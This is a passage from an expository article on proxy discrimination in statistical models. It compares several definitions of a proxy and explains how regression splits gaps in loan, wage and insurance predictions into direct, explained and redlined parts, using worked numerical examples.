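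The second dataset described 1,994 American communities, using the 1990 census and FBI crime figures for 1995. The researchers predicted each community's violent crime rate from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. Their protected attribute was the Black percentage of the population minus the white percentage.

In the crime-rate model that Yeom and colleagues examined, the proxies for race were strong. The single input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs reached at least 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one input made little difference, because related inputs took its place. The association with race was 0.48 for actual crime rates and 0.65 for the predictions, which they describe as the model amplifying bias. However, some increase is normal in any regression that fits well, because predictions leave out the random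 variation that weakens the correlation in the outcomes.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5. It varied far more than the predictions did because other terms in the model cancelled most of it. It is debatable whether a model "uses" a component that its other terms mostly cancel. Tschantz describes a rival causal definition, under which this kind of cancelling can mean that the model does not count as using a proxy.

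### Proxy power

In response to the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-based university admissions, Fagan proposes a way for courts to compare whole models when choosing between them. For each covariate, an analyst measures how strongly it correlates with the protected attribute and how important it is in explaining the outcome, then combines the two measures, for example by multiplying them. The total over all the covariates is the model's proxy power. If two models are equally accurate, the law should favour the one with less proxy power.

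Fagan imagines two lending models that both predict repayment with 95 percent accuracy. One uses credit score, income and age, and has a proxy power of 0.08 for race. The other uses digital traces such as the applicant's device and email provider, and has a proxy power of 0.05, so the lender should use the second model. Fagan also imagines an employer whose screening program recommends 60 men and 40 women. When the employer removes undergraduate major, which is correlated with sex, the program recommends 50 of each and predicted profit stays at $20 million, so the employer can hardly claim a business need for the variable. For cases where reducing proxy power slightly lowers accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers could cap proxy power.

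Fagan also measures proxy power by adding race to the regression and seeing how far R-squared rises. R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains. If it rises from 65 to 70 percent, the model's proxy power is 5 points.

This second measure has a serious flaw, because the rise in R-squared measures only what race explains beyond the covariates. In Žliobaitė's data, education alone explains 78 percent of the variation in pay, and adding ethnicity raises this by 22 points to 100 percent. Suppose the data also recorded country of birth, and only the five immigrants were born abroad. A regression on education and birthplace would reproduce the employers' discriminatory rule exactly. Adding ethnicity would then not raise R-squared, so the formula would score zero despite containing a perfect proxy. The sickle cell model would also score zero, but correctly,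 because race adds nothing to the test. Fagan warns that R-squared can mislead when a model is biased or has many variables, but this problem would remain even with perfect data.

### The hard proxy problem

Hellman, a law professor, doubts that statistics can settle what a proxy is. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson had separated the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a model from what she called the "hard proxy problem" of saying what makes something a proxy. Hellman sorts the existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional ones.

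On Gabbrielle Johnson's historical account, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against a protected group. It need not be correlated with the group today. Zip code is a plausible proxy for race on this account. Membership in a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease is probably not a proxy for genes, because these people would seek each other out even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

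The intentional account comes from American constitutional law. In *Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The court refused to treat the law as sex discrimination unless the legislature had passed it "because of" its effect on women and not merely "in spite of" it. By this standard, a regression contains almost no proxies unless someone deliberately put them there. The same standard can count against efforts to increase diversity. In July 2025, the US Attorney General told recipients of federal money that neutral criteria acting as proxies are illegal if they are intended to advantage or disadvantage people by protected characteristics.

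Hellman argues that each account matches a way people use the word "proxy", and that the word itself doesn't make any one of them correct. People want to know whether to treat a covariate as if it were the protected attribute. Hellman calls a covariate that deserves this treatment a normative proxy. Using one is not always wrong, but it needs as strong a justification as using race or sex itself. To identify normative proxies, one first has to decide what discrimination is. If discrimination means acting for a certain reason, only deliberate proxies count, but if it is enough that race or sex causes the different treatment, unintended proxies can count too. One also has to explain why the law protects some traits and not others.

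Hellman herself holds that causes are enough, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A hiring program that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, therefore uses a normative proxy for sex. A preference for students whose parents did not go to college is not a normative proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to admit more Black and Latino students. Zip code in lending is a closer case, but it is a plausible normative proxy because people associate excluding borrowers by zip code with redlining.

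This account explains why Datta and colleagues needed a human judge and Yeom and colleagues needed an exempt input, but it is difficult to apply to a large regression. The meaning of marking down Wellesley graduates is clear, but it is hard to say what a weighted sum of 58 census variables expresses, even if it tracks race as closely as the sum in the crime data.

### Four hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly in cases that regressions can easily produce. The last column of the table covers a model that contained proxies before someone adjusted its scores.

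| Definition of a proxy | Correlated covariate with a zero coefficient | Two identical covariates | Ten weak covariates, jointly strong | Scores lowered until averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated with the group | Proxy | Both are proxies | Each looks weak | Still proxies |
| Predictive because of the group | Not a proxy | Both or neither | Proxy as a set | Open to argument |
| Coefficient shrinks when the label is added | Not a proxy | No definite answer | Many small changes | Still proxies |
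| Associated and influential | Not a proxy | Depends on the coefficients | Proxy | Still a proxy |
| Proxy power, as a sum of products | Zero | Double or zero | Too low | Unchanged |
| Deserves the same treatment as the protected attribute | Not a proxy | Answers can differ | Unclear | Still proxies |

No definition does well in every column. This fits Tschantz's conclusion that the term covers a cluster of related concerns with no firm cutoffs. Tschantz also suspects that any attempt to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either use an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

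**A zero coefficient** is the easiest case, and only the correlation definition misclassifies it. But a restricted coefficient can be zero because its two parts, b₁ and Δ, cancel. In the salary example with better-educated immigrants, this would happen if the penalty for immigrants were about 1,786. The restricted regression would then predict the same salary for everyone, and adding ethnicity would raise the coefficient on education from 0 to 100. Immigrants would lose the reward for their extra education even though the restricted regression used no covariate.

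Identical covariates cause problems for every method based on coefficients, because least squares does not determine how to divide the weight between them. Coefficients of 0 and 0 predict exactly as well as 5 and −5. With the second pair, the first term alone is an influential component, even though the two together change nobody's prediction. Datta and colleagues accept that the way a formula is written can matter. They proved that no definition based only on how inputs map to outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once, because a proxy's effect can cancel out. Fagan's sum depends on how the analyst measures each covariate's importance. If the analyst uses a separate regression for each, the duplicate doubles the covariate's contribution to the total. If the analyst measures what each adds to the other, both contribute nothing. For Hellman, even a perfect statistical match does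 not settle whether a covariate is a proxy, since attendance at Wellesley might coincide with an obscure code that nobody associates with women.

Weak covariates can combine into a much stronger proxy. Take ten that are uncorrelated with one another, each with an association of 0.05 with the group. If their terms in the model have equal variance and are all associated with the group in the same direction, their sum has an association of 0.5. Yeom and colleagues designed their search to find such sums. The earlier method of Datta and colleagues examines one expression at a time, and they acknowledge that it can miss many proxies that have little influence individually but a lot together. With squared correlation as the measure of strength, Fagan's sum gives the ten covariates together a tenth of the proxy power it gives a single covariate equal to their total.

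A combination of facts can also act as a proxy in a single decision. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) treats an explanation of a decision as involving proxy discrimination if the facts in it do not mention sex but fit only men. In its example, Yahya, a man, counts as a good credit risk because of facts that hold only for men.

Yeom and colleagues describe a racially discriminatory policing model that someone tries to repair by lowering the scores of arbitrarily chosen members of the disadvantaged group until the groups' averages are equal. The model is still unfair to the members whose scores stayed the same. The US Supreme Court has likewise ruled that equal overall results are not a complete defence against a disparate impact claim.

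An invented example shows how the component method detects this. Ten people in one group each have a risk score of 50, and ten in the other each have 40. Lowering five of the first group's scores to 30 makes both averages 40. The original score is still a component of the repaired model, with an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5. The influence is 0.5 because the original scores have a variance of 25 and the final scores have a variance of 50. Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, whether this is proxy discrimination depends on whether the "practice" is the original scoring, which disproportionately harms one group, or the whole procedure, which on average does not. The component method requires access to the formula, because an auditor who sees only the final scores cannot separate the original score from the adjustment.

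## Splitting the gap between groups into direct, explained and redlined parts

An analyst who has the group labels can use regression to split the gap between two groups' average predictions into three parts. The direct part comes from the label itself, the explained part from differences in the covariates, and the redlined part from covariates standing in for a label that the formula leaves out. Johnson and colleagues described this split in a 2016 paper, last revised in 2022. Labour economists have divided wage gaps in a similar way since 1973, but one popular version of their method mistakenly omits the group label from the regression. The covariates can then stand in for it, as they can when a lender deletes race from its model.

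### Splitting the coefficient and splitting the label

Johnson and colleagues start from the omitted variable formula, in which a covariate's restricted coefficient equals its full coefficient plus λβ, the part of the label's coefficient β that the covariate absorbs. They call the full coefficient the "direct" effect and λβ the "indirect" effect. Most writers on discrimination use these words in almost the opposite way, for routes from group to outcome. In their usage, the direct component of a gap comes from the label when covariates are equal, and the indirect component comes through the covariates. The effect of education within a group is therefore "direct" for Johnson and colleagues, but it produces what most writers call the indirect component of the gap.

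Their less familiar step is to split the label itself. The regression of s on x gives everyone a predicted label ŝ, which is a guess at their group from their covariates. The full prediction then becomes

full prediction = b₀ + b₁x + βŝ + β(s − ŝ)

The term βŝ depends only on the covariates, so a formula can contain it without using anyone's group. Johnson and colleagues call it the disparate impact term. The term β(s − ŝ) is what the label adds beyond anything the covariates reveal, and they call it the disparate treatment term. A restricted regression loses the treatment term but keeps the impact term, hidden inside its coefficients. (Their 2016 text says at one point that the treatment term is the one that lets redlining through. By their own equation, it is the impact term.)

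The legal names match these parts only loosely. A court could also find disparate impact in b₁x, for example if a lender had no business need to ask about education, but Johnson and colleagues' disparate impact term covers only the part of the label's effect that the covariates can predict.

### A thousand loans

Johnson and colleagues' invented loan data, with two education levels and two groups, are small enough to check by hand. The last row of the table treats education as a legitimate covariate. Its estimates come from the full regression, but the group label adds the same average amount to everyone's estimate.

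| | A, low education | B, low education | A, high education | B, high education | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 450 | 150 | 100 | 300 | |
| Defaults | 225 | 60 | 20 | 30 | |
| Full regression | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 24.5 points |
| Restricted regression | 47.5% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 17.0 points |
| Education legitimate | 45.5% | 45.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.5 points |

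Let x be 1 for low education and s be 1 for group A. In percentage points, the full regression is 10 + 30x + 10s, and the regression of s on x is ŝ = 0.25 + 0.5x. The restricted coefficient on education is therefore 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 35.

Splitting the label into an impact term and a treatment term shows how the model builds a single prediction. A member of group A with little education has a predicted default rate of 50 percent, of which 40 percentage points come from the constant and education, 7.5 from the impact term and 2.5 from the treatment term. For a member of group B with little education, the treatment term is −7.5, which cancels the impact term and leaves a prediction of 40 percent. Without the label, the lender cannot apply the treatment term and predicts 47.5 percent for both.

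The same arithmetic works for the group averages. Low education is 48.5 percentage points more common in group A, and 30 percent of 48.5 is 14.5, the part of the gap that education explains. In the full regression, the other 10 points are the direct component, which brings the gap to 24.5. In the restricted regression, 7.6 of those 10 points disappear and the remaining 2.4 are the redlining effect, which gives a gap of 17.0. The 2.4 points are already part of the direct component, so adding them to the 24.5 would count them twice.

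Removing these 2.4 points barely reduces the lender's accuracy. Johnson and colleagues' error figures imply that the squared error, summed over all the loans, is 191.5 for the full regression, 193.4 for the restricted one and 194.0 when education is treated as legitimate. Predicting 33.5 percent for everybody would give 222.8. Moving from the restricted estimates to the fairer ones raises the squared error by 0.3 percent, so it would be hard to defend the redlined part as necessary for predicting defaults.

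The remaining gap of 14.5 points is acceptable only if the difference in education between the groups is also acceptable. If education is suspect, Johnson and colleagues use different estimates, which have no gap.

### Why the redlined part equals β times R²

In the loan data, the redlined part is 2.4 points out of 10. This fraction, 0.242, is the R² from regressing the label on education, which is the share of the variation in group membership that education accounts for. In any least-squares regression where the label shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, the redlined fraction equals the R² from regressing the label on the covariates, however many there are.

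The first of the proof's three steps is to find the restricted prediction. The treatment term β(s − ŝ) is a multiple of the error from regressing the label on the covariates, so it has mean zero and is uncorrelated with every covariate. Least squares leaves out such a term, so the restricted prediction is b₀ + b₁x + βŝ.

When s is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the gap between the groups in the average of any quantity z equals Cov(z, s) / Var(s). For z = ŝ, the covariance is Cov(ŝ, ŝ) + Cov(ŝ, s − ŝ). The second term is zero because a least-squares error is uncorrelated with the prediction, so the covariance equals Var(ŝ).

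The gap in ŝ is then Var(ŝ) / Var(s), which is the definition of R². Writing x̄ for a group's average, the three gaps are

full regression: b₁(x̄_A − x̄_B) + β

restricted regression: b₁(x̄_A − x̄_B) + βR²

legitimate covariates only: b₁(x̄_A − x̄_B)

In the loan data, the average predicted label, which a restricted regression treats as the probability of belonging to group A, is 0.659 for members of A and 0.417 for members of B. The difference is 0.242, so the restricted regression produces 24.2 percent of the 10-point gap between the groups that using the label openly would have produced.

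The rule also fits two other invented examples, Žliobaitė's salaries and the court dates of Yang and Dobbie.

| Example | Label's coefficient (β) | R² of label on covariate | Redlined part | Explained part | Gap with label left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 10 points | 0.242 | 2.4 points | 14.5 points | 17.0 points |
| Salaries | 500 | 0.146 | 73 | 260 | 333 |
| Missed court dates | 33.0 points | 0.253 | 8.3 points | 27.1 points | 35.4 points |

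With several covariates, the redlined part, βR², is the sum of a contribution from each. Covariate j contributes λⱼβ times the difference between the groups' averages of xⱼ. An auditor can use these contributions to see whether the effect comes mainly from, say, address or employment history, although some may be negative.

### Why richer data make omission less effective

Leaving out the label removes a share 1 − R² of its direct effect. Adding a covariate to a least-squares regression can never lower R² on the data used to fit it, so each new covariate tends to make omission less effective. (Some of the increase can be chance. In a small sample, even random numbers will appear to predict the label a little, so an analyst should measure R² on people who were not used in the fitting.)

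Suppose the lender in the loan example also records addresses. Among people of the same group and education, addresses don't help predict default, but together with education they raise R² to 0.9. The redlined part rises from 2.4 points to 9, and the gap that remains without the group label rises from 17.0 to 23.5. Deleting the label now removes only one point of the 24.5-point gap.

New covariates can shrink the redlined part if they account for why the groups' outcomes differ. If group A defaults more at equal education only because its members have lower incomes, adding income to the model reduces β to zero, and the redlined part vanishes however well income predicts the group. A covariate that explains only some of the difference can shrink or enlarge the redlined part. If it cuts β from 10 to 6 points but raises R² from 0.24 to 0.6, the redlined part grows from 2.4 to 3.6 points.

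A more flexible model has the same effect as more data. In the salary data, fitting the average at each level of education raises R² from 0.146 to 0.6 and the redlined part from 73 to 300, even though no data were added.

Calculating R² doesn't require outcome data, so a lender with group labels for a sample of customers could work out, before fitting any model, what share of a direct effect would remain if it left the label out. This is a better guide than looking for one covariate strongly correlated with the group, because R² reflects all the covariates together.

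The label's effect also becomes harder to separate from that of the covariates as R² grows. The sampling variance of β is proportional to 1 / (1 − R²), so at an R² of 0.9 it is ten times what it would be if the label and covariates were uncorrelated. At an R² of 1, least squares cannot separate the two effects. The correction that Johnson and colleagues recommend is therefore least precise when R² is high, which is also when simply omitting the label works worst.

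Johnson and colleagues also tested their method on about 6,500 ratings of red and white wines, with colour as the protected attribute and ten measurements, such as acidity and sugar, as covariates. To simulate prejudice, they raised the ratings of a random 70 percent of the white wines by one point. Over 1,000 repetitions, the coefficient on white wine rose by an average of 0.7 and the others hardly moved. The full regression therefore put all of the added prejudice into the colour coefficient, where an analyst can remove it. A restricted regression would have shifted a share R² of it to the coefficients on the chemical measurements, and they note that such measurements often predict colour almost perfectly. They admit that the result is trivial because the increase was random among the white wines. If judges had favoured only the sweeter ones, the coefficient on sugar could have changed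 too.

### Wage gaps and the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way of splitting wage gaps in 1973. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition fits a separate regression for each group and divides the gap in average outcomes into an explained and an unexplained part. With group B's coefficients as the reference, it is

explained part = (x̄_A − x̄_B) × slope in B

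unexplained part = difference in intercepts + x̄_A × (slope in A − slope in B)

The explained part is how much B's average outcome would change if B had A's covariates but kept its own slopes. The unexplained part is the rest of the gap, and economists often use it as a measure of discrimination. In the loan data, education has a slope of 30 in both groups, so the explained part is 14.5 points and the unexplained part is 10, exactly as in the full regression.

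Researchers often don't want to treat either group's coefficients as the non-discriminatory standard. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, lists the alternatives. Some economists average the two sets of coefficients, weighting them equally or by group size. Others, following proposals by David Neumark and by Oaxaca and Michael Ransom, fit one pooled regression to everybody, without a group label, and use its coefficients.

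The pooled regression is the same as a restricted regression, so it includes the redlining effect. In the loan data, its coefficient on education is 35, which makes 17.0 points of the gap explained and only 7.6 unexplained. The explained part supposedly reflects education, but it now includes the 2.4 redlined points. Jann derives this from the omitted variable formula for a case where men are better educated and women are underpaid, and remarks that "the difference in wages between men and women is explained by sex". Jann recommends always including a group indicator in the pooled regression.

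Elder, Goddeeris and Haider (2010), in *Unexplained gaps and Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions*, also find that the pooled method systematically overstates how much of the gap the covariates explain. As a single measure of the unexplained gap, they favour the coefficient on a group indicator, which is β in the full regression. The pooled method's error is always βR², so it overstates the explained part when the label's effect and the explained difference have the same sign.

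The direct and explained parts can have opposite signs. In Johnson and colleagues' original data, white wines score 0.24 points higher than red wines on average, but 0.14 points lower at equal chemistry. Chemistry therefore explains 0.38 points, more than the whole gap. A pooled regression would attribute less than 0.38 points to chemistry, because its estimates of the rewards for chemistry would absorb part of the penalty for being white. The ratings would seem to favour white wine if judged by the raw gap, but red wine if β, the difference at equal chemistry, were read as prejudice.

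Economists also use the decomposition to see which covariates contribute to the gap. For the explained part this is simple, because each covariate contributes its slope times the difference between the groups' averages. Jann warns that the unexplained part has no such natural breakdown. For example, measuring education in years beyond primary school rather than total years changes how much of the unexplained gap is attributed to different returns to education rather than to the intercepts, without changing any prediction. When Jann was writing, most studies gave no standard errors, so readers could not tell whether a small component differed from zero by more than chance.

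### When the slopes differ between groups

The loan example is unusually simple because education has the same effect in both groups. In the health insurance portfolio of Lindholm and colleagues, women make 227 claims per 1,000 policies and men make 160. Smokers hold half of the women's policies and 7 percent of the men's. Smoking adds 27 claims per 1,000 among women but only 7 among men. Smoking therefore explains about 12 of the 67 extra claims if an analyst uses the women's figure, and about 3 if the analyst uses the men's. Both calculations are correct. The first estimates how many fewer claims women would make if they smoked at the men's rate, and the second estimates how many more men would make if they smoked at the women's rate.

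One remedy is to report the difference separately. Jann describes a threefold decomposition, with one part for the covariates, one for the coefficients and one for the interaction between them. With men as the reference group, smoking explains 3 claims, women's higher rates at the men's mix of smokers and non-smokers account for 56, and the interaction accounts for the other 8. This keeps the choice visible, but someone still has to decide whether to count the 8 claims as explained.

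The R² rule also becomes approximate. If we fit a regression with one coefficient for sex and one for smoking and then apply the rule, we get a redlined part of about 14 claims per 1,000. If we instead compare the price that ignores sex with the label-averaged price, we get 16.

Johnson and colleagues allow for interactions by treating the product of a protected attribute and a legitimate covariate as legitimate. This is surprising because it would let a lender charge group A more than group B for the same lack of education, as long as the difference appeared in the slope on education.

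Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, tested whether the choice of reference group can change the conclusion as well as the numbers. They formed 139 overlapping selections of patients from intensive care records and split the gap between men's and women's death rates in each, once with men as the reference group and once with women. With linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained or the unexplained part in 27 selections, but only two of those reversals were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Flexible models produced more reversals. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables, produced 76, of which 19 were significant.

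Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With the women's coefficients, differences in condition at admission explained 2.1 points of this gap, which suggests that the men arrived in a worse state. With the men's coefficients, the same differences explained −0.7 points, as if the men had arrived in slightly better condition. The signs differed because several measurements, including heart rate, were associated with higher mortality in women and lower mortality in men. Neither the −0.7 nor the 3.5-point gap is distinguishable from zero, so the evidence of a real contradiction is weaker than the opposite signs suggest.

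Quintero and colleagues also proved that if every combination of coefficients were equally likely, the explained part would change sign half the time. In their linear regressions, it changed sign in only 11 of the 139 selections, probably because most risk factors work in the same direction for both sexes. They advise reporting the results for both reference groups. Averaging the two, as some economists do, hides any difference in sign.

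### Differences in spread

All these methods divide a difference between averages, and two groups can have equal averages but very different predictions. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted default rate of 20 percent, while half of the other group is at 5 percent and half is at 35 percent. There is no gap to split, but a lender who refuses anyone above 30 percent will refuse half of the second group and nobody in the first.

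*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* measures unfairness as the variance of the groups' average predictions plus the variance of their standard deviations. For a linear model, the variance of the averages splits into a direct part, an indirect part and twice their covariance. The variance of the standard deviations adds a fourth, "structural" part. Equalizing the averages can therefore leave an indirect bias in place.

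Squaring makes the first three parts harder to interpret. In the loan data, the direct part is 17 percent of the variance of the averages, the indirect part is 35 percent and the covariance term is 48 percent, so nearly half of the measured unfairness can't be assigned to either source. The unsquared gap of 24.5 points splits into 10 direct points and 14.5 indirect points. The squared measure is more useful for checking whether a model treats groups identically than for identifying what caused a difference.

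### Covariates that nobody measured

The direct component can reflect unrecorded facts as well as prejudice, because β can. Similarly, Jann points out that describing the unexplained part of a wage gap as discrimination assumes that no relevant covariate is missing. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) uses the more neutral name "structure effect" for the unexplained part, and interprets the split causally only under further conditions.

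Johnson and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that a protected attribute would not matter, or ought not to matter, if a lender knew every legitimate fact about a borrower. The 10 points in the loan data would then reflect missing facts, such as income or drug use, that differ between the groups. But the recorded data would look the same if group membership still mattered after all those facts were known, so no regression on education and group can distinguish the two cases.

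Their correction removes the 10 points in both cases. If the points reflect prejudice in past decisions, removing them is an obvious improvement. If they reflect unrecorded income, the lender loses some accurate information about group A's average risk. Johnson and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that using group membership to guess at missing facts is illegal statistical discrimination. In the 2022 revision, retitled *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, they state that fairness has a precise definition only when every covariate is observed, and they present the regression estimates as a conservative substitute when some are missing.

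The explained part also depends on variables missing from the regression. If borrowers with little education also tend to have low incomes, the 30 points for education include part of the effect of income. Adding income to the regression could then lower education's coefficient, change β and move points between the explained and direct parts, but the total gap would stay at 24.5.

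## Location and other covariates that may carry past discrimination

Education explains 14.5 points of the gap in the loan data. Whether a lender should accept that part of the gap depends on why group A has less education, which the regression cannot show. Johnson and colleagues call a covariate legitimate if its association with the group label is benign, and suspect if the association comes from social restrictions on one group or social benefits to another.

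Education could be a legitimate or a suspect covariate, depending on why groups differ in it. If some communities encourage schooling more than others, Johnson and colleagues regard the resulting difference as legitimate, since ignoring it would raise questions about parents' right to bring up their children as they choose. If the difference arose because universities used to turn one group away, it is suspect. The classification can also vary by country. Finland built its school system around equal opportunity, while American schools differ widely in quality, so an analyst might treat education as legitimate in Finnish data and suspect in American data.

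### Two ideas of equal opportunity

The two labels are based on two ideas from political philosophy. Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone can apply for a benefit and that it goes to the applicants with the most merit, which for a loan means the lowest risk. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone had a genuine chance to acquire that merit. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a caste society that has formal but not substantive equality of opportunity, because anyone can apply and the best applicants are chosen, but only upper-caste families can afford to educate their children.

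American civil rights lawyers make a similar distinction. The anti-classification principle forbids the government to sort people by race, openly or covertly, while the anti-subordination principle opposes laws that keep a disadvantaged group in an inferior social position.

A lender who wants only formal equality treats every covariate as legitimate and removes only the label's own effect, including the part redlined through proxies, while one who wants full substantive equality treats every covariate as suspect.

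### What an address stands for

Location is the standard example of a suspect covariate. An address can stand in for facts the lender lacks, such as education, though it does not itself make anyone a better borrower. It can also stand in for race, and Johnson and colleagues admit that the two roles are hard to separate.

How closely location tracks race depends partly on how finely a company divides the map. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Understanding Potential Influences of Racial Bias on P&C Insurance* (2022) explains that a city or county usually has a mix of residents, while one racial group is more likely to dominate a zip code. Railway lines and highways often separate Black and white areas, even though they seem like neutral boundaries. In the late 1950s, Atlanta's mayor described the route of Interstate 20 as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities". A finer map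 may predict losses better, but it also tends to raise the R² from regressing race on the covariates, and so the share of race's effect that remains in the predictions when a company leaves race out of the model.

Old neighbourhood patterns also persist. The Daily Illini's *Predictive policing models encode problematic assumptions* (2022) cites a report by the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, an advocacy group, on the neighbourhoods that HOLC marked "hazardous" in the 1930s. Of these, 74 percent now have low or moderate incomes and nearly 64 percent are minority neighbourhoods. Because HOLC's lines mostly followed existing conditions, these figures are better evidence that the patterns lasted than that the maps caused harm.

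In car insurance, location can also affect the outcome directly, through traffic, theft, weather and repair costs. A driver's home address predicts fairly well where any accident would happen. The Casualty Actuarial Society cites a 2001 study by the insurer Progressive in which 52 percent of accidents happened within 5 miles of home and 77 percent within 15.

British evidence suggests that these costs account for most of the price differences between areas. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues, in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, analysed 6.1 million policies for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Premiums were higher where more residents belonged to ethnic minorities, but so were claims. In Luton, where minorities are 43 percent of the population, the difference was almost £300. It fell to £28, on a premium of £627, after they adjusted for the insurers'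 expected claims costs, the driver's age, the policy's features and whether the area was urban. The expected costs come from the insurers' own models, which could contain a redlining effect, though actual claims generally followed the same pattern. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025), a campaign report, compares over 1,000 quotes for one imaginary driver, with only the location changed. Local crime and collisions affected the price, and quotes were also 15 to 20 percent higher in more deprived areas.

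An older American study found a much larger difference in premiums that risk did not explain. Ong and Stoll (2008), in *Why Do Inner City Residents Pay Higher Premiums?*, collected car insurance quotes across Los Angeles in 2000 for a 25-year-old single mother with a 1990 Ford Escort. Claims and losses alone explained 53 percent of the variation in premiums between neighbourhoods, compared with 23 percent for race and poverty alone. Yet premiums were $154 higher in mostly Black neighbourhoods than in white ones with little poverty, and claims and losses explained only 3 percent of that gap. Adding accidents and car thefts raised that share to 11 percent.

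These results are compatible because the Black share of a neighbourhood's population was almost uncorrelated with its claim rate. Risk could therefore explain much of the variation across the city but little of the extra cost in Black areas. Ong and Stoll call the remainder redlining, but it may include risks that insurers measured and they could not. (In a later study of four states, including Illinois, ProPublica also found that some insurers charged significantly more in mostly minority areas.)

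A price difference may be unfair even if claims data fully explain it. The transport magazine Access linked the high accident and claim rates in inner Los Angeles to traffic generated elsewhere, so residents were paying for risks that other people's driving created. Formal equality permits the higher price because the insurer's costs are real, but someone who wants substantive equality can still object to it. Barakov and colleagues leave this question open because they did not examine why risk differs between areas.

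Better data could at least separate an address's role as a guide to traffic from its other roles in a prediction. A 2018 presentation to the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, describes devices that record where a car is driven. An insurer with this data needs the address less to estimate traffic, so whatever the address still adds to the prediction deserves more suspicion.

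### Measuring people against their own group

Johnson and colleagues do not discard a suspect covariate. They keep only each person's difference from their group's average, in three steps:

1. Fit the full regression of the outcome on the suspect covariate w and the label s, and keep the coefficient on w.
2. Regress w on s. With two groups, this simply gives each group's average of w. Subtract the average for a person's group from their own w to get a residual.
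3. Multiply the residual by the coefficient from the first step and add the average outcome for everyone.

As a formula, with b for the coefficient on w,

prediction = ȳ + b × (w − average w in the person's group)

*The Discriminating (Pricing) Actuary* (Frees and Huang, 2021) gives the same method for insurance and notes that b does not change if the analyst fits the regression on the residuals instead. It does not change because the full regression already estimates b from differences within groups.

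In the loan data, let w be 1 for low education and 0 for high. The average of w is 0.82 in group A and 0.33 in group B, the coefficient is 30 points, and the overall default rate is 33.5 percent. A member of A with low education has a residual of 0.18 (1 minus 0.82), which adds 5.5 points to the overall rate and gives a predicted default rate of 39 percent. A member of B with low education has a residual of 0.67, which adds 20 points and gives 53.5 percent.

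| | A, low education | B, low education | A, high education | B, high education | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 24.5 points |
| Education legitimate | 45.5% | 45.5% | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.5 points |
| Residual of education | 0.18 | 0.67 | −0.82 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Education suspect | 39% | 53.5% | 9% | 23.5% | 0 |

The groups now have equal average predictions, but members of B have good reason to complain. At each level of education, they default less than members of A, yet their estimates are 14.5 points higher. The estimates are 13.5 points above the actual rates for everyone in B and 11 points below them for everyone in A.

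These estimates make sense only if the difference in education between the groups comes from the structure of society. On that view, a highly educated member of A has exceeded their group's usual level of education by more than a highly educated member of B has, and deserves more credit. Johnson and colleagues compare this with universities that judge applicants against others from the same region. Average scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, differ by more than 17 percent between the highest- and lowest-scoring states, perhaps partly because of school budgets and test preparation.

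Using residuals also creates a legal difficulty. A lender can make estimates without knowing an applicant's group if it treats education as legitimate, but it needs to know the group to calculate a residual. Two applicants with equal education then get different estimates because of their group, which an American court could well regard as disparate treatment.

### Informative and uninformative redlining

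Johnson and colleagues distinguish two redlining effects. Informative redlining misuses a legitimate covariate by letting its coefficient absorb part of the group label's effect. Uninformative redlining applies to a suspect covariate and includes the same effect, plus everything the covariate contributes through the difference between the groups' averages.

If education is legitimate, the redlining effect in the restricted regression is 2.4 points. If education is suspect, the effect is the whole gap of 17.0 points (2.4 + 14.5). The name "uninformative" is misleading here because the groups' different education levels do help predict defaults in the data. The name reflects an assumption that suspect covariates would add nothing if the lender knew every relevant fact.

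They advise against using residuals for legitimate covariates. If education is a fair basis for lending, measuring an applicant's education against their group's average makes group membership itself an advantage or a handicap.

Deciding to treat a covariate as suspect can matter far more than removing informative redlining. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission studied insurance scores, which insurers calculate from credit histories. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10 percent. When the commission built a score that excluded the effects of race, ethnicity and income, the increase was still 8.9 percent. For Hispanic customers, the increase fell from 4.2 to 3.5 percent. Most of the effect therefore came from differences in credit histories, and whether that effect is fair depends on what caused those differences.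 One possible cause is that courts issued debt-collection judgments twice as often in mostly Black communities as in white ones, even after researchers accounted for income.

### Legitimate and suspect covariates together

Most models would contain both kinds of covariate. Suppose the lender accepts education, x, as legitimate but considers location, w, suspect. Some of the difference in where the groups live may come from education, and that part is then acceptable too. The procedure is to fit the outcome on x, w and s, regress w on both x and s, and subtract from w only the part due to s:

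prediction = b₀ + b₁x + b₂(w − λs)

Here λ is the coefficient on the label in the regression for w. The analyst first centres s to keep the average prediction the same.

For example, let w be 1 for people in a high-default district, and suppose that regressing it on low education and membership of group A gives

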